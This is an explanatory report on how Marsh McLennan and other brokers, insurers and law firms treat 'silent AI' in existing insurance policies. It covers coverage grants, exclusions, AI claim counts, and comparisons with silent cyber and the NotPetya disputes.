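# Marsh McLennan on "silent AI" in existing insurance policies

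## What does Marsh mean by "silent AI"?

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from Guy Carpenter, a broker in the Marsh group, cites the case. A company with a bill like this will look to its business insurance, and it will probably find that its policies do not mention artificial intelligence. No clause grants or removes cover for a chatbot's mistake.

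"Silent AI" is an insurance trade term that Wilhelm (2025), in *Silent AI cover*, an article from the law firm Kennedys, defines as AI-driven risk that insurance policies neither explicitly include nor exclude. The term is modeled on "silent cyber", an older name for a similar problem with cyberattacks. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, define it more carefully as a loss that comes about through AI and falls under a non-AI policy that did not clearly contemplate AI as a cause of loss, as a tool, or as something to exclude. They compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and looked for silence in six ordinary types of policy, including cyber, crime and directors' liability. They used insurers' public statements rather than signed contracts, so their results show where silence is likely but cannot settle any particular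 claim.

According to *AI liability not so silent*, an article from Marsh's rival Gallagher, most insurance policies are still silent on AI, and one in five insurance professionals in a survey said their clients had already suffered losses linked to it. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the market was split and had no clear standard.

### How a policy comes to be silent

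A liability policy pays when someone else has a claim against the business. It begins with a grant of cover, which sets out the kinds of harm the insurer will pay for. Definitions fix the meaning of the important words in the grant. Exclusions remove particular losses from cover; some general liability policies, for instance, exclude claims that arise from professional services. Endorsements are documents that the insurer attaches to a standard policy to add, remove or change cover. Insurers often introduce new wording this way because they can attach a page without redrafting the whole contract. In January 2026, for example, ISO, an American body that drafts standard policy forms, issued an endorsement that lets insurers exclude injury and damage from generative AI, as Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes.

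A business usually holds several policies, each with its own grant:

- A general liability policy covers claims that the business caused bodily injury, damaged property, or committed one of a list of wrongs such as defamation.
- Product liability cover, which is often part of general liability, deals with injury or damage that goods cause after they have left the business.
- A professional liability policy (professional indemnity in Britain) pays for clients' losses from negligent professional services, such as an architect's or an accountant's.
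- A technology errors and omissions policy, or tech E&O, is professional liability cover for firms whose technology product or service fails a customer.
- A cyber policy covers data breaches and network attacks, together with the interruption and liability that follow. Insurers sell it on its own or as an add-on to other insurance, as BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, notes.

Larger companies add cover for lawsuits against directors and officers, claims by employees, crime, and media and intellectual property disputes. As a result, no single policy covers every AI peril, according to *Insuring the AI age* (2025) from WTW, another rival broker. A data breach caused by AI belongs under cyber insurance and an injury under general liability, but some losses may fit neither.

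When a policy doesn't mention AI, coverage depends on its ordinary terms, and the buyer may well not be covered. In the chatbot claim, the passenger lost only money, so the claim would probably fall outside the coverage grant of a general liability policy, which covers injury and damage. Under a professional liability policy, coverage would depend on whether answering customers' questions counts as a professional service.

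### Who Marsh is, and for whom it works

Marsh is a professional services group with annual revenue of $27 billion and more than 95,000 staff. Its best-known business is insurance broking. A broker advises a company on what to insure, approaches insurers for it, negotiates price and wording, and helps with claims, but does not carry the risk itself. The broker's client is the buyer, including in any dispute over what a policy should cover.

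The group also owns a reinsurance broker, whose clients are insurance companies. *Broker Overview* (Darr, Kaminski and Waller, 2026) explains that an insurer that has sold policies to the public can use reinsurance to pass part of its liability on to another company, the reinsurer. Different parts of Marsh therefore work for businesses that want their claims paid and for the insurers that would pay them. These two kinds of client worry about different things, which matters for the meaning of "silent AI".

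Marsh McLennan (2025) announced that the whole group would take the Marsh name in January 2026 and that its four businesses would follow from 2027. Previously, the group was called Marsh McLennan, and "Marsh" was only its insurance broker, which is now Marsh Risk. The reinsurance broker, Guy Carpenter, changed its name sooner than planned, becoming Marsh Re on 1 September 2026 (Marsh Re, 2026).

### What Marsh has written

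Marsh has published a fair amount on AI and insurance, but very little of it uses the term "silent AI". The subject appears as early as November 2023 in a set of slides, *Generative AI risks and insurance considerations* (Kim, 2023), which surveys how banks, healthcare providers and entertainment companies might use generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

The word "silent" appears the following June in DLA Piper's *The Insurability of AI risk* (2024), the law firm's interview with two Marsh brokers, Alessandra Corsi and Rossella Bollini. They explained that cyber, professional indemnity, crime, intellectual property and product liability policies typically did not yet exclude claims related to AI. Cover therefore seemed to exist on a "silent" basis, meaning "not affirmatively covered and not explicitly excluded". (A policy affirmatively covers a kind of loss when its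 wording expressly says so.) They knew of only one insurance product made specially for AI risk, though insurers were slowly releasing affirmative endorsements for cyber and crime policies. They thought reinsurers and Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, might start to impose AI exclusions on traditional policies, "creating a gap that will need to be filled", and they expected AI-specific policies to be ready by then.

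The group's main statement on the term is in Marsh's *Two years after ChatGPT*, an undated article that accompanies a webcast. Most of the article covers other topics, such as the varieties of AI, copyright law and internal controls, but it includes a four-sentence passage headed "Avoiding silent AI". Marsh writes there that since January 2020 "the proliferation of cyber exclusions in insurance has created significant protection ...", which it calls "silent cyber". To avoid a similar situation with silent AI, Marsh says, organisations should recognise that generative AI can amplify risks and complicate existing types of insurance.

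In the other two sentences, Marsh advises buyers and insurers to confirm that "technology triggers do not remove coverage intended by the policy". Its example of the problem is an intellectual property policy that stops covering intellectual property claims merely because AI is "a part of the causal link to loss". Marsh also recommends "evolving existing insurance contracts before creating new ones" and keeping the language simple. The passage never defines silent AI, so readers have to infer the meaning from the comparison with cyber.

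Three further articles, also undated, form a series on "myths" about generative AI, and none of them uses the term. Marsh's *Debunking Generative AI myth #1* is about who in a company should be responsible for AI risk, not policy wording. Marsh's *Debunking Generative AI myth #2* lists losses that go beyond cyber and technology, including physical injury after AI has given a customer bad product safety advice, and concludes that the relevant policies span virtually all types of commercial insurance. It also reports that many companies with little or no earlier technology liability are now considering tech E&O cover because they have begun to sell AI-enabled services for a fee. Marsh suggests that a company list the AI models it uses, work out what could realistically go wrong with each, and test those scenarios against the limits of its existing insurance.

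The third article, Marsh's *Debunking Generative AI myth #3*, comes closest to the argument of the "silent AI" passage in *Two years after ChatGPT*, and raises the same concern without using the term. Marsh disputes the belief that generative AI must need new, standalone insurance policies, arguing that the technology has so far extended familiar risks rather than created a new class of risk. Marsh asks whether a bodily injury stops being a bodily injury because generative AI played a part in it, and urges insurers not to introduce exclusions that remove "the core coverage of the line of business to which they are attached".

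The two papers from the reinsurance side, both published by Guy Carpenter in 2024, do not mention silent AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Risk* is about cyber security. *Outlook on AI-Driven Systemic Risks and Opportunities*, written with the modelling firm CyberCube, examines how AI could make familiar cyberattacks more frequent or more damaging. It focuses on accumulation, which occurs when many policies suffer losses from one common cause at about the same time.

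The term does appear in Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, a report of a conference talk by Guy Carpenter staff, which Guy Carpenter (2025) publicised in July. The phrase is the magazine's own and refers to risks in directors' and professional liability policies. Rich McCauley of Guy Carpenter made a similar point, warning that existing wordings may not fully address losses from AI and that worried insurers sometimes respond by writing exclusions. One example was a company officer who consults an AI model before making a decision that investors later dislike.

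Guy Carpenter, the reinsurance arm, had adopted the term by March 2026. Its *Assessing the Current Landscape in AI Risk Quantification* (2026) advises the industry to "identify and start modeling silent AI exposures", and adds that some AI risks extend beyond what cyber policies cover. Two publications from September 2026 discuss the problem without using the term. Cordonnier and Davis (2026), in *Cyber risk in the age of AI*, ask insurers to keep the intended cover clear so that AI does not create "unintended ambiguity inside cyber wordings". Marsh Re's *2027 Renewal Outlook* (2026) says that "wording gaps on AI" create demand for clarity and an opening for insurers to develop products.

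These sources give little basis for attributing a doctrine of "silent AI" to Marsh. The term occurs in one short passage from the broker and one line of advice from the reinsurance arm, and the 2024 interview is a precursor. The underlying position on exclusions is much better documented, mainly in the third myth article.

### Two fears, and two uses of the word

Insurers set premiums by estimating what they will have to pay. If a policy turns out to cover AI losses that nobody considered when pricing it, the insurer has collected no premium for them, and it may have unknowingly sold the same cover in many other policies. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) describes the insurer's side of the problem as unmodelled risk concentrated around a few providers of AI models, so that a fault at one provider could lead to claims under many policies.

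Buyers fear that insurers will refuse their claims. Wilhelm notes that when a professional indemnity policy does not explicitly cover AI errors, insurers may argue that the loss falls outside it, leaving the professional to bear the cost. Even a buyer who is comfortable with the current wording can lose cover at the next renewal if the insurer adds an exclusion. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reported that by October 2026 brokers were urging businesses to check for such exclusions.

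Most writers use "silent" to describe a problem for insurers, at least when they look back at cyber. Kennedys' *Silent AI* describes silent cyber as risks that non-cyber policies covered although nobody had intended it, and Regulation Tomorrow writes of "unintended, unpriced coverage". Guy Carpenter, the reinsurance arm of Marsh's own group, uses the word the same way. Intelligent Insurer's *Guy Carpenter failure to find silent cyber solutions might lead to downgrades*, an interview with two of its staff, gives "unintended or non-affirmative coverage" as another name for silent cyber. In 2020 Guy Carpenter took on a software partner to search insurers' policies for such exposure (Insurance Journal, 2020).

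*Two years after ChatGPT* reverses this meaning. It uses "silent cyber" for the gap left after insurers added exclusions, so the term refers to cover that buyers lost rather than cover that insurers gave by accident. If an insurer adds a complete AI exclusion to a professional liability policy, that solves the problem in the common usage, even if the buyer dislikes the result, because the policy is no longer silent, but in the usage of Marsh's article the exclusion creates the problem.

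Marsh does not explain why it uses this meaning, and there are only four sentences to go on, so loose drafting is a possible explanation. But the meaning fits the broker's position. Marsh holds that many existing policies already respond to losses from generative AI, and the law firm Fenwick likewise describes silent AI as implicit cover that exists because nothing specifically excludes it. If that is right, silence mostly works in the buyer's favour, because the buyer can still argue that a loss falls within the grant of cover, which a clear exclusion would prevent. A broker for buyers therefore has more reason to worry about insurers adding exclusions than about silent policies. John Doyle, the group's chief executive, showed the same priority in October 2026 when he warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance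 Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

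## How would existing policies respond to an AI loss?

Marsh's answer rests on the claim in its third myth article that generative AI amplifies familiar risks but has so far created no new class of risk, whereas the internet created cyber risk. Marsh gives four examples. Data privacy is an old worry that grows when developers train models on huge volumes of data that may include sensitive material. People spread harmful content on social media long before they could generate misinformation at today's scale. Intellectual property infringement is also a familiar risk, although it is unsettled whether developers may train models on protected work without permission. Technology has always produced errors, and generative AI adds hallucinations, which are false but plausible outputs.

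Marsh writes in *Two years after ChatGPT* that "a bodily injury event is still a bodily injury event", whatever technology was involved. In effect, the kind of loss determines which policy responds. If a warehouse robot breaks a visitor's arm, the loss is a bodily injury, which general liability insurance covers.

The insurer Chubb takes a similar view to Marsh, calling AI a "multiplier of existing insured perils" in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*. In *The End of 'Silent AI'*, the law firm Fenwick says coverage usually depends much more on the kind of claim someone brings than on the technology behind it. Fenwick adds that this creates a "classification risk", because the claimant's lawyers choose how to frame the claim. If a hiring tool rejects older applicants, they may sue the employer for discrimination, which falls under employment practices insurance. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage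 Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) adds that directors' liability insurance might also respond. If the employer sues the vendor over defective software, the claim falls under the vendor's technology errors and omissions policy.

Existing policies may not cover a familiar risk, though. General liability policies do not normally pay for mistakes that cost customers only money, as in the Air Canada case. *Gallagher Re*, an article on Captive.com, reports that Gallagher's reinsurance arm believes most AI risks, including hallucinations, fall outside traditional general liability cover. Those risks can still be familiar, since this view concerns only what one type of policy pays for. According to Saini, Nick Studer, who runs Marsh Risk, in October 2026 described a second category of AI risks that expose gaps or flaws in existing insurance, and was open to a third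 that would be unique to AI, though he was not certain that it exists.

### What each policy needs before it pays

Under general liability, the robot accident is a bodily injury, and a chatbot's defamatory statement may be one of the listed wrongs. Some other losses are harder to classify as "injury" or "damage". In *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, the plaintiffs alleged psychological and emotional harm from a chatbot. PropertyCasualty360's *Umbrella and excess liability challenges in the era of autonomous tech* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the standard bodily injury wording covers such harm. The answer is clearer for data. PropertyCasualty360's *Electronic Data Liability Coverage Form* (2015) explains that the standard American form does not count electronic data as tangible property and excludes damages for its loss or corruption, so an AI agent that wipes a customer's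 database has not damaged "property" under that form.

Product liability cover also requires injury or damage, and a product must have caused it. The standard example is a self-driving car that crashes because its AI failed, and the car is plainly a product. A model that customers reach through a website is harder to classify. Gallagher says the answer depends on how the policy wording treats the AI system, on the jurisdiction and on specific exclusions. WTW notes that the European Union is updating its product liability rules so that people harmed by AI can sue without proving negligence. That should bring more claims to these policies, but it does not change the meaning of "product" in a given policy.

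WTW's example for professional liability insurance is a doctor who misdiagnoses a patient because of an AI tool. In the talk that Actuarial Review covered, Jess Fung of Guy Carpenter pointed to lawyers, who now use AI for research and contract review. WTW warns that these policies are written assuming human oversight and that it is unclear how they apply to autonomous AI. If an accountant checks an AI draft and misses a mistake, the mistake is the accountant's, but if the client gets the figures straight from the software, an insurer could argue that no professional provided a service.

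Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, point out that when an AI tool repeats an error, the losses might count as one claim or many, and that each claim has its own limit and deductible (the part the buyer pays). To take invented figures, suppose a policy has a $100,000 deductible and a $2 million limit per claim, with no annual cap, and an AI tool makes the same mistake for ten clients. If each client loses $80,000, the insurer pays $700,000 on a single combined claim but nothing on ten separate claims, because each is below the deductible. If each client loses $500,000, the buyer is better off with ten claims, for which the insurer pays $4 million, than with one, for which it pays only the $2 million limit.

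Technology errors and omissions insurance is usually the closest fit for a company that sells AI. It would apply, for example, if a faulty AI trading algorithm cost a client money. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI, quoted by Reinsurance News, considered these policies the most exposed to claims over the output of large language models, though they thought such claims unlikely for now. According to WTW, the policy requires clear negligence and excludes injury and damage. Negligence may be hard to establish when a company uses a model trained by someone else. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes such companies as legally responsible for output from models whose training they cannot inspect.

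Brokers disagree about whether the ordinary wording of these policies is enough. Jennifer Wilson of WTW told Snape (2026), in an interview for *The cyber market is still working out AI coverage*, that some wholesale brokers (specialists whom other brokers turn to) think the definition of "technology products and services" already covers AI, while others are negotiating broader language. Still others believe that cyber policies need wording that affirms AI cover but technology policies do not, a view Wilson called "not accurate".

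Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks at present. John Farley of Gallagher says cyber insurers generally confirm cover for attacks that use AI, but losses from AI that does not perform as intended can extend to other policies. According to WTW, cyber cover requires a breach, and AI can disclose information without anyone breaking in. At the same talk as Fung, Matthew Berninger, an analyst in Marsh's cyber risk center, gave the example of an employee who asks a workplace assistant about a health condition and learns that a colleague may have it. Chubb regards a chatbot's leak of personal information as a cyber or privacy incident like any other, but an insurer whose policy requires unauthorized access could disagree. WTW adds that if the leaked material belongs to the policyholder, such as proprietary code, the policyholder's own losses may be uninsured.

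Rich McCauley's example of the officer who consulted a model falls under directors' and officers' insurance. By Marsh's test, the investors' claim is an ordinary complaint about a bad decision, in which the model took the place of an adviser. WTW cautions that the policy excludes fraud and does not cover the cost of repairing the AI.

### Exclusions that are older than generative AI

Marsh lists several exclusions that already apply to AI losses, and argues that insurers should consider these before writing new ones.

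Cyber exclusions now appear in virtually every line of insurance. Some exclude losses triggered by a cyber event, and others exclude losses from the use of a computer "as a means for inflicting harm". The second wording describes hacking better than it describes a chatbot's unintentional error, so these exclusions may apply to fewer AI losses than one would expect from how common they are. In property insurance, Martha Bane of Gallagher says that damage caused by AI would not count as a cyber loss under current definitions and that insurers would probably cover it as physical damage.

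In 2014, ISO introduced access and disclosure exclusions for general liability policies, to keep out data breach claims that the policies were not designed to cover. Ron Beiderman of ISO described three versions to Insurance Journal. The broadest removes cover for injury or damage from any access to or disclosure of confidential or personal information, along with costs such as notifying the people affected. The next is nearly the same but keeps some cover for bodily injury caused by lost or corrupted data. The narrowest applies only to the section on listed wrongs, such as invasion of privacy. Insurers choose whether to use any of them.

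Marsh says that exclusions of this kind may restrict cover for libel and defamation as well as privacy. Beiderman's description supports this only in part. The exclusion applies if a chatbot reveals a customer's medical record. But if the chatbot falsely accuses the customer of a crime, it has disclosed nothing confidential, so the policy may still cover the defamation claim.

Privacy regulation exclusions remove coverage for claims under particular laws. Marsh's examples include the California Consumer Privacy Act, the US law on commercial email and Illinois's biometric privacy act, which covers data such as face and voice prints. Gallagher reports that recent lawsuits under the Illinois act accuse companies of training AI on people's voiceprints and faceprints, so the biometric exclusion is already relevant to AI.

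The professional services exclusion may matter most for companies whose chatbots give advice. It removes even bodily injury and property damage from general liability cover if they arise out of a "professional service". Marsh notes that policies often leave this term undefined, and PropertyCasualty360 reports that disputes are emerging over whether AI harms fall within the exclusion.

Marsh presents these exclusions as a reason not to add more, and they do weaken the case for new ones. But they also mean that a buyer whose policy is silent on AI may have less cover than the amplifier thesis implies, because if AI amplifies a risk the policy already excludes, the buyer has a larger uninsured loss.

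### An invented example: one chatbot, three customers

Suppose a software firm sells a program for running factory machines, with a support chatbot. The chatbot gives customers a wrong maintenance instruction. Customer A follows it, which causes $400,000 of damage to A's machines and injures a worker, who claims $600,000 from the software firm. Customer B's machines are undamaged but run too slowly, and B loses $500,000 in orders. The chatbot also repeats Customer C's confidential data to another user, which costs C $200,000. Together, the three customers and the worker claim $1.7 million from the firm, and none of the firm's policies mentions AI.

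| Loss | Policy most likely to pay | Clause that could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A's machines, $400,000 | General liability (property damage) | Professional services exclusion |
| A's worker, $600,000 | General liability (bodily injury) | Professional services exclusion |
| B's orders, $500,000 | Technology errors and omissions | Definition of the insured products and services |
| C's data, $200,000 | Cyber | Requirement that a breach took place |

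The general liability insurer may dispute even Customer A's losses, which look the easiest to insure because they are plain damage and injury. It may argue that advice on maintaining industrial machinery is a professional service. The firm can answer that the chatbot is part of its product, and the insurer can reply that advice is not a product. If the insurer wins, the firm will turn to its technology policy, which typically excludes injury and damage. The whole $1 million would then be uninsured, because each policy excludes it as a loss for the other to cover.

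This result has little to do with AI. The same two clauses would have applied if a human support engineer had given the same wrong answer by telephone. That supports Marsh's claim that the risk is an old one, but it doesn't help the firm.

Customer B suffered no injury or damage, so the general liability policy does not apply and the claim fits best under the technology policy. The technology insurer might argue that the policy covers the software the firm sells, and that a free support chatbot is not a listed product or service. It might also deny that the firm was negligent. Without negligence B may have no case against the firm, so this argument matters mainly if the firm owes B money for another reason, such as a contractual guarantee.

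For Customer C, the cyber insurer could object that nobody broke into anything. The firm could then claim on its general liability policy, but an access or disclosure exclusion would probably bar the claim, and a privacy regulation exclusion might too if C sued under one of the named laws. The technology policy is a better second choice, because giving away customers' data is a failure of the support service.

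The firm's insurers could pay anything from nothing, if the firm loses every argument, to the $1.7 million less the deductibles, if it wins them all.

### How many AI claims have there been?

If Marsh is right, few disputes of this kind have reached insurers so far. In *Two years after ChatGPT*, Marsh wrote that there had been few claims specific to generative AI. It mentioned an isolated incident in which criminals used deepfakes on a video call to defraud a multinational firm of $25 million. In October 2026, John Doyle, the group's chief executive, still spoke of "very limited claim activity to date", Saini reported. Marsh has not published a claim count to support either statement. Evercore ISI's analysts saw no insurance claims from bad output by large language models.

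Gallagher's survey seems to suggest the opposite, since one in five insurance professionals reported client losses. The trade magazine Carrier Management (2026) describes the question as covering "a loss or claims due to AI-related risks" in the past year. According to Gallagher (2026), the polling firm Opinium surveyed 1,250 business leaders in Britain, the United States, Japan, India and several other countries in November and December 2025. Another Gallagher announcement describes the sample as 1,250 organizations in only four countries.

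Gallagher included insurance professionals in its survey for the first time. They were apparently a separate group from the 1,250 business leaders, whom the broker "also polled", according to *Policy wordings written for 'pre-AI world'*, an article on an Australian insurance news site. Gallagher's announcements do not include the number of insurance professionals or how Opinium chose them, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

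Even with a large and careful sample, the question would not measure the number of claims, because it asks whether any client has had a loss or a claim. If 100 brokers each had 100 different clients, and 20 of the brokers each knew of one client with an AI loss, one in five brokers would answer yes, although only 20 of the 10,000 clients, or 0.2%, had a loss. Two professionals who work for the same client may also report the same event. "AI-related risks" could include deepfake fraud, while Marsh was writing about claims specific to generative AI. The survey is good evidence that some clients are having losses they blame on AI, and it is compatible with Marsh's description of claims as "few".

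Marsh's thesis weakens its own statements, because if AI losses look like ordinary injuries, privacy breaches and bad advice, insurers will tend to record them as such. Chubb expects many AI incidents to present as familiar claims rather than "AI claims", and Paige Cheasley of Gallagher says it can be tricky to attribute a loss to AI when AI was only part of a larger problem. The count of AI claims would therefore likely be low even if AI were already contributing to many losses.

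Lawsuits are easier to count. Gallagher refers to more than 200 active cases involving AI and machine learning. It also reports that Testudo, a specialist AI underwriter, has found that American lawsuits over generative AI are growing at a sharply accelerating rate. More insurance claims are likely to follow because liability policies are meant to pay for lawsuits, although some defendants will have no relevant insurance or will never notify an insurer.

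The survey also has a result that favors Marsh. Among the professionals who reported losses, just over half said that insurance had covered them in full, 44% said in part, and 3% said not at all. Those professionals were a fifth of a group of unknown size, and nobody has published the policies or claims behind their answers. These limited figures suggest that existing insurance usually pays for some of an AI loss, but often not all of it.

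## Is silent cyber a good guide to silent AI?

British regulators identified the silent cyber problem before the attack that made it famous. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers' finances, met insurers, brokers, modelling firms and security companies between October 2015 and June 2016. In a letter afterwards, the PRA already used the word "silent" and applied it to "all risks" and liability policies.

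An all-risks property policy covers any physical loss or damage that it does not exclude. If a hacker makes a machine overheat and the factory burns down, the policy covers the fire, even if the insurer never considered hackers when setting the premium. In July 2017, days after the NotPetya attack began, the PRA published its expectations of insurers. *Cyber underwriting risk* (Sweeney, 2019) summarises these as actively managing silent cyber risk, agreeing a strategy at board level and building up expertise.

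### NotPetya and two disputes about war

The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, describes the attack in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). Hackers broke into the Ukrainian maker of M.E. Doc, a program that businesses used to send tax data to the Ukrainian government, and hid malicious code in the program's routine updates. Merck, an American drug company, received the updates through a server in Ukraine. On 27 June 2017 NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds, and eventually more than 40,000, encrypting their data and leaving them unusable. The malware reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft.

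Intelligent Insurer reported that PCS Global Cyber, which estimates industry losses, put the insured cost of NotPetya at more than $3 billion and attributed 90% of it to silent cyber. On those figures, more than $2.7 billion came from policies that insurers had not written as cyber insurance.

Merck claimed on 26 all-risks property policies, with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Most of the insurers it sued had settled by the time of the appeal, but eight were still contesting $699,475,000. The policies were not strictly silent, because they defined physical loss to include the destruction or corruption of "any computer data, coding, program or software". The insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. They argued that "hostile" covered any government act that showed ill will, and their consultant, Kroll, had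 concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack.

The trial court rejected this in December 2021. It noted that both sides knew cyberattacks were becoming more common, yet the insurers "did nothing to change the language" of the exclusion. The appeal court agreed in May 2023 that the exclusion required military action and that an attack on the customers of a civilian accounting program did not qualify. It declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. New Jersey's Supreme Court took up the case, but Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before oral argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). The terms are confidential.

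Mondelez, the owner of Oreo and Cadbury, had a similar dispute with Zurich American over a claim of about $100 million, after NotPetya disabled about 1,700 of its servers and 24,000 laptops. Mondelez's property policy expressly covered damage from "the malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction", SecurityWeek reported, but Zurich refused to pay, citing the policy's war exclusion. The companies settled on 27 October 2022, the day their two-week trial was due to close, according to *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close* (Wood, 2022). The terms of this settlement are confidential too, Cybersecurity Dive noted, and because the case settled, there is no ruling on the Mondelez policy.

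Both disputes therefore show that old exclusions, as well as silence, can leave cover in doubt. Merck and Mondelez had wording that named damage to data and software, but still spent years in court because an old exclusion might have applied to a new kind of attack. The same could happen with AI. A software firm might persuade its general liability insurer to state in the policy that it covers AI, and then lose a claim under the professional services exclusion.

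The Merck ruling also helps AI policyholders argue, at least in New Jersey, that an insurer that knows about a new risk but leaves an old exclusion unchanged should not expect a court to extend that exclusion to the new risk. Insurers can respond to the ruling by writing new exclusions early.

### How clarity produced gaps

The PRA surveyed insurers in 2018 and found that they still had work to do on silent cyber. In January 2019 it told them to draw up action plans within six months, according to Reinsurance News' *PRA calls for silent cyber action from Lloyd's, UK insurers* (2019). Lloyd's went further that July, announcing in Market Bulletin Y5258, *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019), that every policy at Lloyd's would have to either grant cyber cover or exclude it.

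The rule first applied to policies that covered the buyer's own property and began on or after 1 January 2020. These spanned 19 classes of business, from nuclear plants to livestock. Liability policies and treaty reinsurance, which covers a whole portfolio of an insurer's policies, were to follow in two phases during 2020 and 2021. Underwriters had to amend any policy that was still silent.

Lloyd's accepted whichever option an insurer chose. Exclusion was the easier way to comply for an insurer that could not estimate its cyber losses. Marsh dates the gaps in cover from the month the first phase began, although its article does not mention the bulletin.

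A gap opens when an exclusion removes a loss from one policy and no other policy covers it. Suppose malware shuts off the cooling at a chemical plant and the resulting fire does $20 million of damage. An all-risks policy that was silent on cyber would probably have paid. If the insurer adds a cyber exclusion, the owner has to claim on the cyber policy, which may cover lost data and income but not burnt buildings. If so, both policies are clear, but neither covers the $20 million of damage. Marsh's complaint is therefore reasonable, though Marsh does not estimate how large the gaps became or how often buyers closed them.

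### Where the analogy holds

With silent cyber, insurers first gave cover they had not priced and disputed some of the claims, then excluded the risk from ordinary policies and sold dedicated policies for it. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, expect insurers to handle AI much as they handled cyber between 2018 and 2020. They write for CyberCube, the modelling firm that worked with Guy Carpenter in 2024. They predict that insurers will exclude AI from standard property and liability policies, cover it explicitly in cyber and specialty policies, perhaps with low limits, and consider separate AI policies for entirely new losses.

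Fenwick also sees AI following the path of cyber, but faster and with a more fragmented response. It warns that insurers may narrow cover through a changed definition or a question on the application form, which a buyer can miss more easily than a page headed "AI exclusion".

The order of events is already different, though. Cyber exclusions spread after a loss of more than $3 billion, and Lloyd's set a deadline for its market. Insurers have introduced AI exclusions while claims are still few, and Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo already sell dedicated AI policies. Insurers have also faced less pressure to adopt uniform wording. Two Australian regulators wrote to financial firms about AI in April and May 2026, but as Regulation Tomorrow describes the letters, the regulators addressed governance and cyber defences and did not tell insurers to grant or exclude AI cover. This weaker pressure may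 partly explain the fragmentation Fenwick describes.

### Where it breaks down

Merck had an all-risks property policy, an advantage that many AI claimants will lack. The appeal court explained that under New Jersey law, the policyholder first shows that a loss falls within the policy's basic terms, and then the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies. The first step is easy with an all-risks policy because it covers whatever it does not exclude. Liability policies list the harms they cover, and an AI loss may not be among them, as the Air Canada example showed. Laux and colleagues expect AI to produce many third-party claims, the kind that liability policies are designed for. They add that a company may have no cover when its AI harms only the company itself. Buyers therefore probably benefit less from a policy's silence about AI than they used to from silence about cyber.

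The larger difference is that a cyberattack is usually a distinct event, with a date, a point of entry and a list of damaged machines, while AI is a tool that people use in ordinary work. Laux and colleagues point out that AI can cause harm without an attacker, while working exactly as designed. One of their examples is a report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the Australian government for about A$440,000. It contained fake citations and a fake legal quotation generated by GPT-4o, and Deloitte refunded part of the fee. An insurer could call this an AI loss or a consultant's careless report, which professional liability insurers have always covered. Chubb's view of AI supports the second description.

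Cyber risk was less clearly defined than this suggests, but insurers managed to work with the blurry boundary. Lloyd's told its insurers to include "accidental acts or omissions" in their definition of cyber risk, and the definition was circular, since it covered any risk "where the losses are cyber-related". Rich McCauley of Guy Carpenter noted in the talk that Actuarial Review covered that cyber insurance also paid for business interruption after the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which involved no attack.

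Buyers would lose much more cover from an unclear boundary around AI than from one around cyber. A property insurer that excludes cyber still covers nearly all fires, storms and floods. But if an accountancy firm uses AI in most of its work and its professional liability insurer excludes any loss "arising from" AI, the firm could lose most of its cover. To replace it, the firm would need a separate AI policy that covered professional mistakes. Other companies would need such a policy to cover injuries, discrimination and defamation as well. Laux and colleagues doubt that any single policy, whether for cyber or for AI, could cover all of this. Silent cyber is therefore a fairly good guide to how insurers will behave, but the Lloyd's remedy, which let insurers choose freely between granting and excluding cover, would suit AI badly.

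### Could one model cause losses everywhere at once?

NotPetya was expensive because one piece of malware hit many policyholders at once. Whether AI could do the same matters a lot to insurers, even if the average loss stays the same. An insurer might have 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 AI claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year, and almost always between $7 million and $13 million. If the claims instead all come from one flaw in a shared model, and that flaw appears once in a hundred years and affects every policyholder, the long-run average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing for 99 years and $1 billion in the other one.

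To modellers, a "single point of failure" is a shared technology whose failure could disrupt many companies. In August 2024 Guy Carpenter, Marsh's reinsurance arm, wrote that an AI vendor "becomes a single point of failure" for all customers using its models, and cited several ChatGPT outages. Its November paper with CyberCube left whether AI is a single point of failure for further research, because AI was complex, unpredictable and newly adopted, and the effects of a failure would depend on how critical AI was to each business.

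By spring 2025 the team's view was more reassuring. McCauley told actuaries in Toronto that companies did not use AI widely enough, or depend on it for enough of their revenue, for it to be a single point of failure. CyberCube and Cyence, the two leading cyber catastrophe modelling firms, agreed that the early effects of AI would be more frequent, more severe and more efficient attacks. McCauley's view is compatible with the 2024 statement, since a vendor can be a point of failure for its own customers without being large enough to cause an insurance catastrophe.

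Other points in the talk were less comforting. Matthew Berninger, the Marsh analyst, said that if an attacker can now carry out 100 attacks a week instead of 10, the result "could start to look like an aggregation". He also worried about AI companies gathering huge amounts of training data in one place. Jess Fung of Guy Carpenter asked whether AI mistakes can be undone. Some researchers think cyber losses have a natural limit because companies can restore their systems. But when ChatGPT falsely said a Norwegian man had murdered his children, OpenAI could apparently only block the statement, not erase it.

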